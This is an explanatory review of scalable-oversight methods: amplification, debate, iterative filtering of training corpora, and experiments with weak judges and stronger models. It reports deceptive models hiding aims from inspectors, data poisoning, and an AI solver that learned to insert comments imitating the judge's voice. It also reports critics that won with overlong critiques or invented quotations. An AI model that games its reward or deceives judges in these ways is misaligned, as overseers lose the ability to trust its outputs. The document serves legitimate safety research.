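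### Whether imitation preserves the overseer's intent

Distillation trains a model to match answers, which it can do without learning what the overseer meant. The training questions must also cover all the smaller questions that will come up later, since a model may behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Hubinger worries most about a deceptive model, which gives the expected answers during training because it is pursuing some other aim.

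One version of amplification that he analyses adds an inspection to each round. *H* and copies of the previous model examine the new one, including its internals, for signs of deception. This team can produce answers at least as good as those the new model learned to imitate. But the new model may have found a more efficient way to produce those answers and become stronger than the team. Even a model weaker than the team might escape detection if deception is easier to hide than to find.

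A perfect imitation of a careful person would have only that person's faults. If the imitation is approximate and the only test is whether people can tell the difference, the model may also have any flaw that people cannot detect. Christiano accepts that perfect imitation is implausible. He relies instead on a stronger overseer that can see how the weaker model reached its answers, and on separate techniques for finding the rare situations in which a model would behave badly. He regards both as hard, unsolved problems, so amplification is only one part of his plan.

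Pretraining creates a further difficulty. Dung and Mai (2025) write in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that amplification is argued to be safe because everything the stronger model can do originates in human supervision. They note that amplification and debate both assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining. In the 2018 algorithm, *X* starts out answering at random, but a pretrained *X* already has knowledge and habits from its corpus that do not come from any decision by *H*.

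Distillation also discards the tree. Christiano and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the trained model may find a much more efficient way to solve the whole problem than solving the pieces separately. But it makes oversight harder, because anyone can read the questions and answers of *H* and the copies while they work, whereas the new model may reach the same answer by a method nobody has seen.

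### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

Suppose an insurer asks for a new pricing formula. One copy identifies the postcodes with the most claims, another estimates how much customers in each postcode would pay, and a third fits a formula to the results. All of the work looks reasonable, and none of it mentions ethnicity. Under the finished formula, one ethnic group may still pay far more than another for the same risk. *H* could catch this by asking how prices differ between groups, but only if *H* thinks of the question.

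Critics have generalised the problem using a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for replying to messages in Chinese. The replies make sense, but the person doesn't understand them and cannot influence what the conversation is about. If nobody in an amplification tree understands what the whole tree is doing, the good intentions of its members may have just as little influence on the result.

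Christiano agrees that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. In his view, harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever action will win people's approval. He plans to start with weak agents that do not optimise in this way, and to combine them into a more capable team that does not do so either. He concedes that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, in which case amplification would have failed. His reply does not provide a way to tell whether a large tree avoids this kind of optimisation. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thinks that his proposals obscure the core difficulty of alignment. Christiano is not convinced that there is a single deep difficulty.

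Amplification is also vulnerable to a version of the obfuscated arguments that occur in debate. If *H* wants to know whether the product of two very large primes is itself prime, *H* can divide the smaller numbers into ranges and ask copies of the model whether each range contains a factor. A copy that always answers "no" will be right about almost every range, but *H* will wrongly conclude that the product is prime. Expanding the whole tree of questions would expose the error, but the tree is far too large.

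### One branch or the whole tree

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification. They show that the two correspond to different definitions of PSPACE, the class of questions in their debate theorem. Debate matches the definition based on games between two opponents, and amplification matches the one based on questions that repeatedly split into smaller ones. So in theory, debate and amplification should be able to answer similar questions.

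Debate, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it, zooms in on one claim in the tree that is easy to verify, while amplification fills in every branch. For the ledger, a debate judge makes eleven checks, and an amplification tree contains 2,047 lookups and additions. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the judge gets every check right about 99% of the time, but every step in the tree is right about 13% of the time. But eleven checks are enough only because both debaters already know the subtotals, and amplification is a way of training a model to know them.

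The two methods also give models different incentives. In amplification, an independent copy answers each smaller question and has no stake in the larger one, while in debate the model that answers is defending a position. Irving and colleagues see an advantage in this rivalry when useful questions are hard to think of. An amplification tree that compares two destinations at a time needs ten levels to find the best holiday among 1,000. A debate needs two statements, because Alice names her choice and Bob names a better one if he can. Amplification gains the same advantage if the model that asks the questions is trained as an opponent that exposes inconsistencies in the answers.

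Debate has more trouble with judgements that depend on many considerations at once. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it. This works perfectly when the considerations add up independently, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it gives the right result when the considerations interact. In amplification, *H* sees an answer on every consideration before deciding, but still has to know how to combine the answers.

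## The argument that a corpus is easier to check than a model

Debate and amplification both start from a pretrained model, which already has knowledge and habits that no overseer chose. Robin Young has proposed overseeing the training data they come from. A model filters its own training corpus, developers train a new model on what remains, and people check the documents instead of the model. The preprint's number dates from January 2025, but the second version cites work from 2026, so the current form of the argument is about a year newer.

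### Filtering the same corpus repeatedly

Developers already remove harmful documents before pretraining, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes this as a promising way to reduce dangerous capabilities. Young proposes doing it in a cycle:

1. The developer trains a model on the corpus.
2. The model judges every document against written principles, such as a rule against text that encourages violence.
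3. The developer deletes the documents that the model rejects and trains a new model on the rest.
4. The new model filters the remaining documents, and the cycle repeats until a model rejects nothing.
5. People read a sample of the final corpus.

Young argues that the method is a form of scalable oversight because people can read the corpus it produces. A table in the paper compares documents with neurons, reward models and AI arguments, and rates documents as "easier" to verify. Even a single round produces a verdict on every document, which Young thinks could help interpretability researchers.

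A single document is easier to check than a single part of a model. A reader can tell that a web page praises a massacre, whereas one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Documents also stay the same while people examine them, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. However, an overseer has to check a corpus of perhaps a billion documents and then work out how a model trained on it will behave. A debate judge may have a harder text to read, but it is much shorter and bears directly on the answer in question.

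Young offers only theory and asks researchers who can afford to pretrain models to test the idea. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) had already tried one round of something similar in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 366 GB of web text and wrote sentences expressing views they wanted to remove, such as racist ones. They then added each sentence after the opening of each document. If the model rated the sentence a likely continuation, they took this as a sign that the document shared the view and marked the document for removal.

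Eleven people at their company read samples of the results and judged 9.4% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of those marked for keeping. Models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic output. The filter was clearly better than chance, but at that rate a billion kept documents would include 6.6 million harmful ones.

### What the convergence theorem proves

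Young proves that repeated filtering converges to a self-consistent corpus, one where the model trained on it approves every document in it. Let *D*₀ be the original corpus, and let *D*ₜ₊₁ be the documents in *D*ₜ that the model trained on *D*ₜ approves. Each corpus is a subset of the one before. A finite corpus can shrink only a finite number of times, so eventually a round removes nothing, and the corpus is self-consistent.

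This argument holds whatever the principles are and however well the model applies them. A filter that rejects every document with an odd number of words reaches a stable corpus after one round. A filter that approves everything finishes immediately, and one that rejects everything ends with an empty corpus. The argument does require the model's verdicts to be fixed. Training involves some randomness, so a second model trained on the same final corpus might reject part of it.

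A self-consistent corpus can also be worse than the original. Suppose the principles forbid dangerous medical advice, but most documents about diabetes claim that a herb cures it. A model trained on them may learn the claim as fact, in which case it would keep advertisements for the herb and might reject pages that tell patients to stay on insulin. If it did, the next model would be trained only on the advertisements and would approve them all. A deceptive model could produce the same result deliberately by keeping documents that favour its aims.

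The proof also relies on never restoring a deleted document. This makes the first model's mistaken deletions permanent, even though it learned from the dirtiest corpus. But if each model could reconsider the original corpus, the process might never settle. A model trained on guides to spotting fraud might delete them for describing fraud too closely. The next model, trained without them, might classify them as harmless and restore them.

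Young also shows that harmful content decays if the quality of the filter stays constant. If every round removes 90% of the remaining harmful documents, a million of them shrink to 100,000, then 10,000, then 1,000. Constant quality is quite a demanding assumption, though Young calls it weak. The first model missed the 100,000 documents left after the first round, and running the same filter again would remove none of them. To keep the quality constant, the second model has to catch 90% of those documents.

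Suppose 50,000 of the million harmful documents are of a kind that no model in the series recognises, and each round removes 95% of the others. The first round still removes about 90% of the total. But after three rounds, about 50,000 harmful documents remain instead of 1,000.

### Whether a cleaner model is a better filter

Repeated filtering therefore helps only if training on cleaner data improves a model's judgement of documents. For toxic language, the evidence suggests that it makes that judgement worse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares 1.5-billion-parameter models that were trained on differently filtered versions of the same web corpus and then trained further to identify toxic text. The strictest toxicity filter, which kept 61% of the data, roughly halved the models' tendency to produce toxic text, but it also lowered their scores for identifying such text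 by an average of 5.2% across four tests. The largest drop on a single test was from 84.2 to 75.6. A filter that removed the least toxic documents raised the average score by 1.4%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, up to 25% of the data. The more toxic text a model was trained on, the better it detected toxicity. Adding toxic text also increased the total amount of text, but general ability improved only with moderate additions, so volume alone probably does not explain the result.

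These are small models, and a larger one may need fewer examples to recognise harmful text. Ngo and colleagues found that models smaller than their main one did not reliably identify the target documents. They also warned that their filter might miss kinds of harmful text that are rare in the corpus. If this is true of filters in general, each successful round of filtering makes the remaining harmful text rarer and so harder for the next model to find.

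A developer could avoid this by training a separate filter on the rejected documents. That might well work better, but the filter would no longer be the model trained on the clean corpus, so passing the filter would not make the corpus self-consistent in Young's sense.

The experiment closest to the full cycle gives some support for repeating it. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) used 11.5 million image-caption pairs from the web, many of them mismatched. They trained a model, had it select the 30% of pairs that seemed to match best, trained a new model from scratch on the selection, and repeated the process. Over four rounds, the average score on 38 tasks rose from 13.5 to 14.6, 15.4 and 15.6. Better models selected better data, although the last gain is within the variation between runs. But a single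 model scored 18.4 when trained on all the data for as long as the four models combined.

That filter looked for mismatched captions rather than harmful content. A model can learn from clean examples what a good match looks like, but the toxicity results suggest that recognising harmful text depends partly on having seen it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also warn that a model trained only on its own selections can drift towards a biased set of easy examples. To prevent this, they had each model score the whole dataset again, and their recommended method mixes the selected pairs back into the full data. Young could not easily adopt either safeguard, because scoring the original corpus again would undermine the proof of convergence and mixing would bring back every harmful document.

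### The cost in useful documents

Some documents are both harmful and useful, so filtering may reduce a model's ability. Young gives a lower bound on the share of useful documents that survive, but the bound fails as stated. In a corpus with 100 harmful documents and 1,000 useful ones, where 10 are both, a filter that removes only those 10 keeps 990 useful documents, or 99%. The bound is 99.9%, which would allow the loss of only one.

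If the filter had picked its 10 documents at random from the 100 harmful ones, it would have removed one useful document on average, since one in ten of the harmful documents is useful. But filters don't pick at random, and a clear explanation of a dangerous subject may be both more useful than a confused one and more likely to be rejected.

If the filter removes only harmful documents, it can lose at most the useful documents that are also harmful. Let *H* be the set of harmful documents, *U* the set of useful ones and *R* the number removed. The share of useful documents kept is then at least

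1 − min(*R*, |*H* ∩ *U*|) / |*U*|

where |*H* ∩ *U*| is the number of documents in both groups. In the example, this gives 1 − 10/1,000, or 99%, which is exactly what the filter keeps.

Real filters also remove harmless documents. Of the documents that Ngo and colleagues' filter marked for removal, readers judged 83% to be harmless, and another 6% discussed or opposed harmful views without promoting them. The bound needs an extra term for useful documents that the filter removes by mistake. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), a theoretical analysis of repeated training with an imperfect filter, accounts for both kinds of error at every stage, although its filter separates real from synthetic data. A filter that wrongly rejects 2% of the remaining harmless documents in each round will have discarded 18% of the original harmless documents after ten rounds.

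The number of useful documents is also only a rough measure of what a model can do. If the 10 deleted documents were the only ones that explained how to treat a rare kind of poisoning, the model would not learn that subject, even though 99% of the useful text remained.

### What a clean sample rules out

At the end of the cycle, people read a sample of the corpus. Suppose the corpus contains a billion documents, and they read 3,000 at random without finding a bad one. If a share *p* of the corpus is bad, the probability of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^3000. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper limit on bad documents is about 0.1% of the corpus, or a million documents. For a clean sample of *n* documents, the limit is roughly 3/*n* of the corpus.

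A much smaller sample is enough to find common faults. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, scored as toxic. A random sample of 100 would contain at least one of them about 99% of the time. A few hundred documents would also be enough to discover that a filter rejects mostly harmless text.

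Rare faults are much harder to find, yet researchers have changed a model's behaviour with only a few hundred documents. If 250 bad documents are scattered among the billion, a sample of 3,000 has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, people would have to read about 12 million documents, and on average they would find three of the 250. At a minute per document, the reading would take 200,000 hours, or roughly 100 person-years.

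These calculations assume that readers recognise every bad document. If they miss half, a clean sample of 3,000 gives an upper limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. A reader may spot a racist rant within a minute, but finding a security hole in a program or a wrong dose in a pharmacology paper takes longer, and many readers could not do it even in an hour. Overseers can read such documents but cannot easily check them, which is the same problem a rater has when they cannot judge a model's answer.

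Sampling is much more efficient when the auditor knows where to look. If all 250 documents were in a known group of a million, such as pages from certain websites, reading 12,000 documents from that group would give the same 95% chance of finding one and take only 200 hours. But a clean result would be no evidence about the other 999 million documents.

### Using a model to read everything

A model could read the whole corpus, which avoids the limits of sampling. But when bad documents are very rare, even an accurate reader produces mostly false alarms, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose the model recognises all 250 bad documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about a million documents, and only one in 4,000 of them would be bad. Checking every flagged document at a minute each would take a person more than eight years. For half of the flagged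 documents to be bad, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 4 million.

A second model with the same accuracy could check the flagged documents. If its mistakes were independent of the first model's, about 1,000 false alarms would remain alongside the 250 bad documents, and a person could read all 1,250 documents in about 21 hours. If it instead repeated a tenth of the first model's false alarms, about 100,000 would remain.

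A developer who only wants a cleaner corpus can delete all million flagged documents without checking them. This removes about 0.1% of the data, including every bad document the model found. False alarms matter more to an auditor who wants to know whether the corpus contained bad documents, what they were and where they came from.

The greater danger with the filter is the documents it misses, all of which are in the part of the corpus it approved. The last model in Young's cycle cannot be used to find them, because the cycle stops only when that model approves everything. For that, the auditor needs either human readers or a different model.

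An auditor could borrow the opposing model from debate and reward it for finding the worst documents in the final corpus. People would then read only the documents it found, as the judge of the ledger debate looks up only the entry that Bob disputes. This could save a lot of reading, but a clean result would mean little unless the model was good at finding bad documents. The auditor could test this by hiding known bad documents in the corpus, though the test would be less informative about kinds of document the auditor had not thought to hide.

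### From acceptable documents to an acceptable model

Suppose people could read the entire corpus and found every document acceptable. To conclude that the model is acceptable, they would still have to assume that training on acceptable documents produces acceptable behaviour. Neither Young's convergence theorem nor any amount of sampling establishes this. The model's behaviour also depends on how it combines what it learned from the documents, on post-training, and on the requests it receives.

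Harmful abilities can come from harmless material. A model trained on thousands of honest charity appeals has learned much of what it needs to write a fraudulent one. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues more generally that safe data can support a harmful task even after a filter has removed every harmful sample. Training data can also have side effects on behaviour unrelated to its subject.

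Image generators provide some evidence of this gap. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained only on images approved by a safety filter still produced unsafe ones. The rate was 23.1% when the training data were 1.5 million real images from the web. The paper attributes this to the models' ability to combine elements of safe images into unsafe ones. It rejects the alternative that the filter had let some unsafe images through, but that is hard to exclude completely because the data were clean only by the filter's standard. Filtering text presents the same difficulty.

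Later training on only safe images did not fix the problem. In one comparison, it raised the rate of unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model with the cleanest pretraining data. These rates may not carry over to language models, especially ones trained to refuse harmful requests. But they show that approving every item in a dataset does not guarantee safe output, at least if the filter's approvals are reliable.

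A corpus that would fail the audit can also produce an acceptable model. Li and colleagues found that toxic pretraining data made toxic output easier to suppress afterwards. A developer who wanted a polite chatbot might therefore have reason to keep some documents that the written principles would reject.

Young acknowledges that documents that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. One page might give a woman's home address, another the dates of her holiday, and a third where she hides her spare key. A reader could reasonably approve each page, but a model that had learned all three could help a burglar.

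Checking every combination of documents isn't feasible. A billion documents form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, so a computer that checked a billion pairs per second would need about 16 years, and there are far more groups of three. Random sampling doesn't help either, because a sample of 3,000 documents has about a 1 in 100 billion chance of containing both documents of a particular harmful pair.

Other collective faults are easier to detect because they affect the make-up of the whole corpus. Suppose it contains 10,000 accurate reports of trials in which a drug worked and no reports of the trials in which it failed. Every report would pass an audit of single documents, but a model trained on them would probably overestimate how well the drug works. An auditor could discover the imbalance by counting favourable and unfavourable reports, if someone thought to check that drug.

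## Experiments in which weaker judges hear stronger debaters

Experiments test how debate works when debaters play imperfectly and judges make mistakes, which the theorems don't allow for. Researchers use questions with known answers, so they have to create the gap between judge and debaters artificially.

### Two ways to weaken a judge

One way to make the judge weaker than the debaters is to withhold a text. Two debaters read a short story and argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge who has not read the story then picks one of the two answers, and would be right half the time by guessing. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, describes stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words and debaters who can show the judge certified quotations.

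This design imitates an overseer who lacks knowledge, and it works with human judges. But the judge could settle the question by reading the story, whereas people who supervise a superhuman system may have all the relevant documents and still not be able to follow the reasoning. Debate may also help in these tests simply because it points the judge to the right passages, which a good search tool might do as well.

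The other way is to show everyone the same material and use a less capable judge, usually a smaller language model. This gap in skill is closer to the problem of supervising superhuman systems. However, the judge is no longer a person, and a small model may share blind spots with a larger one from the same family. The gap is also no wider than the one between existing models.

### Debates about hidden stories

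Parrish and colleagues published the earliest tests in 2022. In two experiments, human judges read one or two rounds of argument about a difficult text. The arguments did not make the judges significantly more accurate in either experiment.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters and allowed longer exchanges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

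Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debates and consultancies. In debates, 46% of the mistakes followed from an error by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater might avoid. In consultancies, 52% arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would presumably do better. This suggests that debate should improve and consultancy should get worse as debaters and consultants become more capable. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy.

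Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained better results with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% with neither the story nor a debate. The researchers also made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the one a judge model found most convincing. Judges became more accurate because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

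That finding is encouraging, since training for debate rewards persuasion. But it may depend on the setting, where an honest debater can usually find a quotation that supports the true answer and the judge can trust that the quotation is real.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate more widely in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their nine tasks included reading questions about a text hidden from the judge, as well as mathematics, logic and image questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges included much weaker models, such as Gemma 7B and GPT-3.5.

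Debate beat consultancy on every task. Judges also answered directly, without reading any arguments, and this baseline was harder to beat. Debate did better than direct answers on the reading tasks with a hidden text, but results on the other tasks were mixed: for some judges and tasks, debate made no difference or did harm. A judge that can already work out most of the answers gains little from a debate, and half of what it reads was written by a capable model arguing as well as it can for the wrong answer.

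In a further test, the models chose which answer to defend. Judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy, because an opposing debater challenged it. More capable debaters also made judges more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

In most of these experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that this makes consultancy too easy to beat. Judges predictably do better when they always hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time.

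Letting the consultant choose its answer creates a different problem, because the judge can then be accurate without providing any oversight. On a sample of school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would be more than 90% accurate. The same judge would also believe a later model that chose to lie.

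Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much an agent gains by telling the truth. Let *t* be the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and *f* the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer after an agent has argued for that one instead. The agent score difference is

ASD = ln *t* − ln *f*

If *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 in favour of honesty. For the judge who believes everything, *t* and *f* are both 1 and the difference is zero, however accurate the judge is.

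To avoid infinite values, the experiments used a version of the measure based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(*t* − *f*). With a consultant who is wrong half the time, the judge's average confidence in the true answer is (1 + *t* − *f*)/2. Both quantities increase with *t* − *f*, so the measure ranks the old form of consultancy just as the judge's average confidence would. The criticism therefore affects how impressive it is to beat consultancy more than it affects the ranking. The new measure is most useful for protocols in which the agent chooses its side.

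Sudhir and colleagues tried the method on 100 mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as agents, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate gave the largest incentive to be truthful. Consultancy did worse than leaving the judge alone or having the judge read one argument without asking questions. They suspect that conversation gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. The experiment used one small judge and easy questions, so it was more a demonstration of the method than a strong result.

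### Debate as a source of reward labels

The most detailed recent test is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which asked whether debate helps a weak judge decide which of a stronger model's answers to reward. A proposer writes a solution and defends it, while a critic says whether it agrees and why. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy condition, the proposer still defends its own solution, but there is no critic.

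The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. A program can check the answers in both collections.

They scored the labels by macro-F1, which averages the judge's score for identifying correct answers and its score for identifying incorrect ones. Accuracy can be high even for a judge that approves every answer. If 74% of the answers are correct, that judge is 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.43.

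| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater / judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy / debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
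| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings. Judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more of the right ones. The puzzle results are less precise than the code results because there were few puzzles. For the two Opus models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 26 points.

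In the last two pairings, any gain was too small for the experiment to detect. Elasky and colleagues give two reasons. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had nothing useful to add. The judge also did less of its own checking once a critic was present. The last column of the table shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves. For gpt-oss-20B, that share fell from 82% to 31%, as the model began to summarise what the two sides had said instead. Both problems occurred in the same pairings, so the study can't show which mattered more.

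The size of the gain also depended on how good the judge was without a critic. For the first pairing, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points, a larger judge cut it to 3.3, and both changes together cut it to 1.9, which was no longer statistically significant. Scores under debate barely changed, while scores under consultancy rose. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate for that pairing.

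*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, says that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability. They rewrote the paper in June and added a mathematics setting. Together with the test of the larger judge, this result suggests that debate is useful only within a limited range, because a judge that is too weak can't use the criticism and one that is nearly as good as the critic doesn't need it.

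Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Later rebuttals changed few verdicts, so a single independent critique worked as well as a full debate. A second consultant who wrote and defended another answer did not help as much as the critic, so the benefit probably did not come only from the extra computation.

In the successful pairings, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests that the judge mostly followed the critic when it had good reason to. This is reassuring only if the critic is aiming for accuracy. The critics in this study were free to agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained them to win.

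An earlier experiment by the same team shows how debate can amplify the effect of faults in the answer key. On the programming collection BigCodeBench, judges approved 90% of the answers labelled wrong under debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The team traced the difference to faulty problems and tests. In one problem, the instructions included both the first and last day of a date range, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten dates, but the correct output under the test was nine. Both debaters wrote correct programs and the judge approved them, but the programs failed the test. A review found possible faults in 646 of the 1,140 problems.

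### People as judges

These results concern model judges, and people may respond differently to the same arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, with no text hidden from the judges. The 507 human participants had no expertise in the subjects, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic.

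After people read a debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Consultancy made no significant difference, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it. Its percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, in which case the 95% confidence interval for the final figure would include 50%.

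Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they take as a sign that the correction carries over. However, their test gives a *p*-value of 1.0, so the data provide no real evidence of this.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models knew far more about the topics than the human participants did and mostly did not need help, so the comparison with humans partly reflects that difference.

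Human judges' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people voted and the protocol weighted their votes. When similar model judges discussed their answers, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The reverse was true when the group contained different models.

### What happens as the gap widens

A test with one debater and one judge cannot show how oversight will fare against much stronger systems. Engels and colleagues (2025) addressed this by treating oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measuring both sides with Elo ratings. Elo is the rating system used in chess. If one player is rated *D* points below another, the expected chance that the weaker player wins is

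1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player a 9% chance, and a gap of 800 points gives about 1%.

Engels and colleagues give each model a general rating and two ratings for each oversight game, one as the overseer and one as the system that tries to escape oversight. The game ratings stay flat while a model is too weak to play properly, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off when the model has mastered the game. A game can therefore favour the overseer enough to make up for its lower general ability.

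The study used four games: a party game with hidden roles, a debate, a search for faults that someone has planted in code, and a simulated strategic exercise. The researchers then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one and every link has to hold. With the best number of links and a total gap of 400 general Elo points, the results were:

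| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Faults in code | 10.0% |
| Strategic exercise | 9.4% |

The last two figures are close to the 9% that the formula gives for a contest in which the overseer has no advantage. Debate did much better, but some of its lead may come from guessing, since a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by chance.

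The chances of success fall further as the gap grows, and extra links only partly offset this. Suppose a game gives the overseer a bonus worth 400 points. For a total gap of 400, a single overseer has an even chance. With two links of 200 points, each link succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time, but more links lower that figure. For a total gap of 800, the best chain has four links and succeeds only 33% of the time.

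These figures are extrapolations from games between existing models, and the straight-line relationship may not continue. They also rest on the assumption that each link fails independently. If related models share a weakness, one trick might defeat several links in the chain.

### Training models with debate as the reward

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most of the experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the debate research Anthropic described in a 2023 update did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. The 2024 study trained a model by having it debate itself about texts hidden from the judge, and judges' accuracy improved.

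Neither study established whether debate would protect against reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the system that scores it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 by imitating the effect of training without changing the model. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and up to 50 critiques of each solution, then gave more weight to the ones that scored best with a weak judge. On programming problems, solutions selected by the judge's opinion alone were more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference, although the main test had only 28 problems.

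Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, carried out a full training run at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved competition mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the exchange and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

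In the comparison run without Bob, Alice soon learned to deceive the judge. She inserted comments that imitated the judge's voice, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob present, the judge remained much more reliable and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra 2 points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

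Some of that stability may have come from slower learning. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning could delay reward hacking, but it does not obviously explain the higher peak. Ready-made critics that did not learn during training did no better than no critic. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result, but selecting among existing answers can't find tricks that the model would almost never produce without training.

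Debate also created a new way to fool the judge. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but also prevented Bob from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players. They also discuss a concurrent training run on easier problems, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

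When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations and make false claims about Alice's work. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. This fits the original argument for debate better than Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add little, though they used stronger judges and untrained critics.

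Training on the reward overrode the instructions in the prompts. In some runs, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, and she learned to ignore it and solve the problems. But in other runs, Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and he learned to ignore that too. Prompting is a mild test, since a model that had acquired a deceptive aim in earlier training might be harder to correct.

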